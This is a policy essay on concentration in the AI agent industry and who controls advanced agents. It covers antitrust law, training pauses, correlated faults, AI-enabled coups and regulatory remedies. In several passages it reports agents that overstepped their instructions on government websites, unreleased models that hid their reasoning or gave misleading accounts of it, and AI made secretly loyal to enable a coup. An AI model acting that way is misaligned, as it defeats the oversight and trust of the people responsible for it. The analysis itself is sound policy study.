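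### Agents that nobody else can buy

Equal treatment means that a developer must offer its rivals what it offers its other customers. If, as in the earlier example, it rents out last year's agent and keeps the newest for its own accounting firm, every customer gets the same terms and the rivals still lose. The developer could also sell only tax returns and rent out no agents, in which case there would be no terms to compare.

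Courts are more willing to make a company share something it already offers to others than something it built only for itself. American antitrust law rarely forces a company to deal with a competitor, but in 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against a ski resort in Aspen that had ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller neighbour. In 2004, in a case about Verizon's telephone network, it refused to go further, partly because Verizon had never sold the relevant parts of its network to the public and shared them only because the 1996 law required it. Europe's highest court drew a similar line in 2025, when it ruled that Google might have abused its position by keeping an electric-car charging app off Android Auto, its software for car screens, even though the app could do business without it. The reason was that Google had built Android Auto for others to use. Under EU law, a company that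 builds something purely for itself has to share it only if competitors can't do without it, which is much harder to prove.

To cover agents that developers use but don't sell, lawmakers would need a law like that of 1996, which created a duty to lease things that nobody had offered, or one like that of 1906, which stopped railways from carrying their own coal on their own lines. The first kind could, for example, require a developer to rent out any agent it has used in another industry for six months. But it could also force a developer to release an agent kept in-house because it was dangerous, so the law would need a safety exception, which developers could again use as a pretext for refusing access. The second kind avoids this problem because a developer could keep the agent to itself as long as the developer stayed out of accounting. This is the strongest argument for separation over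 open access, and it gets stronger as the gap widens between the models that developers sell and those they reportedly keep internal.

### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union has gone furthest, but its rules apply mainly to cloud computing. On December 8, 2026, it named Amazon and Microsoft the first cloud gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large digital platforms. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their long-standing lead and the difficulty of switching away from their technology, and adds that large investments in AI strengthen their position. The two companies have six months to comply. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objected that Google's cloud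 was not included.

Neither company is close to a monopoly. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) puts Amazon at 28% of the world market, Microsoft at 21% and Google at 14%. The two companies also did not meet the Act's usual thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users, because cloud companies sell to businesses under large contracts and the people behind those businesses are hard to count. The Commission therefore had to investigate for a year instead. A supplier of agents would raise the same difficulty, since one customer might run 10,000 copies that nobody uses directly.

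Few of the Act's duties suit cloud computing. Gatekeepers must let customers move their data out continuously and can't stop them from switching between software that runs on the platform. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The Commission is still investigating whether the Act can deal with cloud services properly. The Act's list of regulated services also includes virtual assistants but not the supply of AI models, so the Act doesn't clearly oblige a developer to rent its best agent to an accounting firm.

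A separate EU law, the Data Act, makes it easier to switch cloud providers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that such rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops supplying them.

Britain's competition authority has more flexible powers. Since 2025 it has been able to give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write rules for it, including duties to offer fair terms and not to favour its own products. It gave Google this status in search in October 2025, covering the AI summaries in search results but not the Gemini assistant. Later that month it gave Apple and Google the status for their mobile platforms. Its cloud computing inquiry had recommended in July 2025 that it consider the same status for Amazon and Microsoft. The authority could in principle also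 give the status to an AI developer if it found that the developer had lasting market power.

The United States relies on general antitrust law, which is slow and, after the Verizon case, unfavourable to companies that want access to a competitor's product. The closest thing to a rule on AI came from the government's search case against Google. In September 2025 a judge refused to break the company up, but barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The advocacy group Public Knowledge has called for utility-style rules for cloud computing and for a law to stop large platforms favouring their own products. A Senate committee approved a bill to do the latter in 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it.

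Scholars have proposed a duty closer to common carriage. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of Korinek and Vipra's study, argues that once AI becomes an essential service like electricity, rules will have to bar suppliers from discriminating, so that a private monopoly can't decide arbitrarily who gets to use it.

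## What concentration would mean for control over advanced AI

Control over AI agents is the power to decide what they will do, what they will refuse, and when they have to stop. A company can have a lot of this control with very little market power. Price caps and equal-access rules don't determine who has it, because they cover only the terms on which a supplier rents out its agents.

In Goldstein and Salib's 2045 scenario, four companies with margins of 1% do about 6% of the world's work. None could raise its prices much, but each would still decide how its agents respond when an employer asks which staff have been talking to a trade union, and could change that response in every copy overnight. Capping a single supplier's price at $1.50 an hour would not remove that power. By contrast, a developer whose free open-weight model ran in most of the world's offices would have a huge market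 share but almost no control, because it couldn't alter or recall copies running on other people's chips.

Several parties share control over a rented agent. The customer gives the daily instructions, the developer's training determines which instructions the agent follows, the cloud company can switch off the chips, and a government can give orders to all three. According to The Next Web, the White House used its national security powers on June 12, 2026 to bar foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, and from the related Mythos 5. The order would have worked the same way on a company with 5% of the market.

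### Racing and the room to pause

The best-known safety argument for having few developers is that competition makes developers rush. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

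Suppose three American developers are on course to automate AI research in months 12, 14 and 15, and a Chinese developer in month 20. If the first pauses for six months, the second still automates AI research in month 14, so the pause delays automation by only two months and the first company loses its lead. If all three pause for six months, nobody automates AI research until month 18. A single American developer on course for month 12 could achieve the same delay alone, and could pause for up to eight months before the Chinese developer caught up.

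Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is about a version of this idea in which Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work) moves into one project. Pooling chips might widen the lead, say by moving the first date from month 12 to month 9. But China might pool its own developers in response and try harder to steal the results, and a large merged project could lose time to bureaucracy. If politicians had set it up to beat China, they might find it hard to stop once it was ahead. Forethought couldn't tell whether merging would speed up the race with China or slow it down.

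Rivals can also push each other to be more careful, which Amodei calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for some safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then tend to take an interest in the practice. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and his account favors the company, but one recent example fits it. Anthropic agreed in September to admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. A sole developer would not face this competitive pressure because it would have no rival to lose recruits to.

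Both leading companies slowed down in 2026 while competing hard. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In late September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. This was its second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and it ended on October 1 (OpenAI, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks and, according to the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet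 the bar".

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model pursues the aims its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

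So competition doesn't rule out pauses, but these were short, and each company decided alone when to start and stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. It also reports that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company short of computing power gives up less by slowing down, so its pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than they look.

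The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median results, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. During a waiting period, a developer can't use a newly trained model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

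| Measure | Delay, Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period (60–90 days for Lifland) | 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. It covers only the pretraining delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to areas such as alignment. The estimates come from the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They assume developers apply the waiting periods to every new model throughout the period of fast progress.

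Pausing pretraining causes only small delays, mainly because research continues in the meantime with models that are only slightly worse. That would be equally true of a monopolist. If all the developers merged, the resulting company would lose less by pausing, but six weeks without pretraining would still cause less than six weeks of delay.

A company that pauses loses much more than everyone else gains. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as estimating that American companies are at most a few months apart and 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer with a three-month lead would therefore give up almost half of it by pausing for six weeks.

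Those figures also imply that a single American developer would gain at most a year by using its whole lead. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. On either view, having fewer American developers helps only a little unless China slows down too.

### The same fault in every copy

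Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent share its mistakes. They mention an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. The model gave bad advice on unrelated matters, and suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. A small fault in training can therefore affect a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, and copying the model spreads the fault across a workforce.

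Whether concentration is dangerous depends on how many of the world's agents must fail to cause a disaster. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance every year of training a dangerous fault into its agents without noticing. The chance that at least one developer's agents are faulty is then 1% a year with one developer and 9.6% with ten whose faults are independent. If one developer's faulty agents are enough for a catastrophe, because they could escape and spread or help someone build a weapon, ten developers are almost ten times as dangerous as one. If a catastrophe requires most of the world's agents to fail together, one developer is far more dangerous, because the chance that at least six of the ten fail in the same year is about one in five billion.

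In practice, faults at different developers aren't independent, because developers use similar methods and buy training tasks from some of the same companies. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their instructions in 2026. So with ten developers, the chance that at least one fails is probably below 9.6%, and the chance that many fail at once is probably above one in five billion. The 1% may also rise if developers hurry, since they would be likely to miss more faults.

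Merging AI projects could make it either harder or easier to steal an agent's parameters. A thief who copies them can run as many copies of the agent as the available chips allow. Forethought notes that a single project would mean fewer security systems to break into and more money to spend on each. But it would also be a more attractive target, and if it were big enough, it could employ more people and occupy more buildings than the separate projects did. Forethought thinks merging would make theft harder for most thieves but might not stop China, which would also try harder.

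Inspecting fewer developers takes fewer staff. If a thorough inspection takes 50 specialists and a country has 200, it can cover only four developers. However, inspectors learn a lot by comparing developers, and rivals have both the skill and the incentive to expose each other's faults. If a government relied on a single supplier, its inspectors, courts and tax offices would probably use that supplier's agents too. If an agent had learned to hide something, copies of it would be unreliable investigators. With a second supplier, inspectors could at least use one company's agents to check the other's.

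### A workforce that follows orders

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, notes that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to process illegal orders. A leader with enough capable AI agents would need fewer of these people. The essay describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Agents could be openly loyal to the head of an institution, someone could secretly train them to serve a hidden master, or a small group could have sole access to the best agents for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

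Concentration makes it easier for one group to gain exclusive access to the most capable agents, and for someone to build secret loyalties into them. If several developers sell similar agents, no group has them to itself, and a company that holds back its best model risks losing customers. Forethought's essay on a single AI project adds that with fewer independent experts, outsiders might not discover a secret loyalty.

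Agents can refuse too, and developers already train them to turn down some requests. If every copy of an agent refused to help with an illegal seizure of power, that could be a firmer barrier than an army in which only some soldiers disobey. But the barrier would depend on the training, and whoever controls the training could remove the refusal from all the copies at once. In the consulting experiments, the agents willing to go on stopped emailing the ones that refused.

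Employees are a check on AI companies today. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worked for the companies they wanted to slow down. A company that replaced most of its engineers with agents would have far fewer people who could sign a letter or resign.

Economic centralization could lead to political centralization without a coup, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this could happen. Companies with concentrated profits can pay for lobbying, and research cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig finds that American policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organized interests more closely than those of average citizens. AI companies also summarize the news and answer people's questions, so they can influence what the public hears. And if people see less reason to study, they may lose skills that democracy depends on, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider this an open question.

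Price regulation would weaken only the first of these, and only partly. Even at a 1% margin, each company in the 2045 scenario would earn in a year over twenty times what all organizations together spent lobbying the US federal government in 2024. A price cap might even give the company a stronger reason to lobby, since its profits would depend on officials' decisions. It wouldn't affect how an agent summarized an election. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that the political danger depends less on centralization itself than on whether someone can hold the powerful to account.

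### Stronger models that stay inside

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were hard to contain or control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all. There is also public evidence of the gap, as an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

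When a developer keeps a model for internal use, customers cannot misuse it, but a few hundred people may direct the most capable agents in the world. Statistics on prices, market shares and benchmark lags would not reveal this. For example, two developers could sell models that score equally well while one of them had an internal model a year ahead of the other's.

Some people Mills describes would keep frontier models inside the leading companies, which would sell products made with them for business, science and mathematics. The developer that took over accounting in the earlier example also kept its model and sold the finished work. A rule adopted for safety could therefore merge the market for models with the markets that use them, even if no developer had planned it. Structural separation would prevent this if it barred developers from selling the finished work, but society would then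 get little benefit from models that were still kept inside the companies.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that internal use isn't necessarily safe either. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. A company that can't tell what its agents are doing has less control over them than owning them suggests. Rules that apply only when a developer releases a model don't cover these cases, so Amodei also proposes risk assessments before internal use.

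### Who could direct the agents and who could stop them

Governments could respond with remedies aimed at control instead of price. Four of them put different people in charge:

| Remedy | Who directs the agents | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Licences with outside inspection | Developers and their customers, within the licence | A regulator, by suspending the licence |
| A public option | A public agency directs its own agents, and private developers direct theirs | The agency can stop only its own |
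| A state-run or merged project | The government, through whoever runs the project | The head of government, or courts and legislators who know enough to act |
| A cooperative | A board that the members elect | The board, or a government with authority over it |

Licensing changes the industry least. Amodei proposes that companies assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block both releases and internal training. Lifland supports all of this, but expects disputes over individual models because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He prefers a limit on the computing power companies may spend on AI research, which is easier to measure.

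Hadfield and Koh suggest licensing agents for particular occupations, such as law or finance, much as governments license people. They also discuss registering every agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. But the law rarely holds anyone liable for things they couldn't foresee, and agents do unforeseeable things. Copying complicates licensing because a licence would presumably belong to a version of the model, so suspending it would stop every copy.

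The power to suspend a supplier is useful only if the regulator can tolerate the disruption. Suppose four suppliers each provide a quarter of the agent-hours that customers use. If the regulator suspends one and the other three can each provide 10% more, customers lose 17.5% of their agent-hours. If there is only one supplier, they lose all of them, including those used for government work, so a regulator might never dare to suspend it. One remedy would be to require suppliers to keep an older, approved model ready to run, so that customers would still have agents during a suspension, though worse ones.

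Price regulation can undermine inspection. If the supplier spends $2 billion a year on safety testing under a price cap, halving that adds $1 billion a year to its profit until the next price review. It would also lose about $1.4 billion if a pause left a fifth of its $60 billion-a-year data centres idle for six weeks. Under rate-of-return regulation, customers would pay for both the testing and the idle data centres, so the supplier would have less reason to cut testing or avoid pauses. A regulator that preferred a price cap could exclude safety costs from it and let the supplier pass them on to customers, after checking that they were real.

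The safety and price regulators should probably be separate agencies. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it in 1974 after years of criticism that promotion had weakened safety regulation. A safety regulator whose main job was to make agents cheap and available would face the same pressure. The two agencies could still share records. Safety inspectors inside a developer would see how it divided its chips between research, its own businesses and outside customers, which is what a price or equal-access regulator most needs to know.

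In a public option, a government agency would offer its own agents alongside private ones. An open-weight model on publicly owned chips, even if it weren't the best available, would give customers a fallback if a private supplier cut them off and give inspectors a separate agent for checking the supplier's. The agency would also know what agents cost to run, giving a price regulator figures that didn't come from the companies. If supply is a natural monopoly, the agency would duplicate some development costs, but the waste would be small if it started from a free model.

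A public option does little about the strongest agents, however, because the agency running it wouldn't own them or be able to stop them. The agency might also find it hard to refuse customers, since American courts limit how far a government body may treat people differently because of their opinions. Those limits protect a newspaper the government dislikes, but they don't help the agency identify a customer who wants help with a weapon.

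A state-run or merged project would put the strongest agents under public authority. It would not need price regulation, because the government would own the supplier. Forethought suggests the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could bar the project from lobbying, buying advertising or investing in the media. These rules would resemble structural separation and open access, with the state as the wholesaler.

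Forethought doubts that such rules would hold. A company in a competitive market has to sell good agents to survive, but a project that shares its agents only because a policy requires it can stop when the policy changes. The project would also be close to the head of government, who might be both the only person able to shut it down and the person with the most to gain from its agents. Forethought's very uncertain best guess is that centralizing would be net bad, mainly because of this concentration of power. The argument applies less directly to a private company that wins the market through lower costs. Such a company would be less close to the government, but might also lack its help with security.

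Several governments could run the project together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects work on this idea. In one note, Forethought tentatively judges such a project feasible and desirable, and drafts a treaty in plain English. Much would depend on the voting rules. If five governments all had to agree before the project used a new model, and any one of them could halt it, no single leader could direct the agents. These rules would also slow the project, which is dangerous if a country outside it is close behind.

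Cooperatives already run some natural monopolies. About one American in eight gets electricity from a cooperative whose customers elect its board. A cooperative that supplied AI agents would have little reason to overcharge its members, so price regulation would matter less. It could also bar itself from competing with them. But it would have to decide how to allocate votes. Suppose it had a million member businesses and the largest thousand bought half of the agent-hours. If votes were proportional to use, those thousand would have as many votes as all the other members combined. If each member had one vote, the largest thousand would have 0.1% of the votes and might leave to build their own agents.

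A cooperative's members don't always have the final say, either. Banks own SWIFT, the cooperative that carries most international payment messages, but in 2022 the European Union barred it from serving several Russian banks. A government could do the same to a cooperative of AI users. The members also wouldn't represent everyone the agents affect, such as people who lose their jobs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention citizens' assemblies as a way to involve the public in major decisions and public wealth funds as a way to share the profits, without endorsing either. A fund whose shares carried no votes would distribute profits without changing who controls the AI.

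### Wide access and misuse

Spreading agents widely limits the power of the companies that make them, but it also gives more people the means to do harm. Forethought argues against a single AI project partly because, if several projects compete to sell powerful AI, everyone else can use it too and its developers have less power over them.

Suppose 10 million customers want to use an agent and 100 of them plan something seriously harmful. Each supplier screens customers with a test that correctly refuses 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. A sole supplier lets in 5 dangerous customers and shuts out about 100,000 harmless ones. If customers can try four suppliers whose tests make independent mistakes, about 19 dangerous customers get in, but almost no harmless customer is refused by all four.

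Competition therefore helps both groups get round a refusal. An open-weight model would let in all 100, since no supplier would screen them. If the four suppliers shared a list of everyone they had refused and honoured each other's refusals, the result would be the same as with one supplier. A shared list could make sense for the few most dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, but for ordinary work it would give up the main protection that competition offers. Hadfield and Koh ask a related question, whether an agent that has broken a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever.

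An independent appeals office could replace part of that protection. If a tenth of the 100,000 harmless customers appealed and each case took two hours, the office would need about ten full-time reviewers. Some of the 95 dangerous customers would also appeal, so the reviewers would need to see why the supplier refused each customer and would sometimes have to keep the reason secret.
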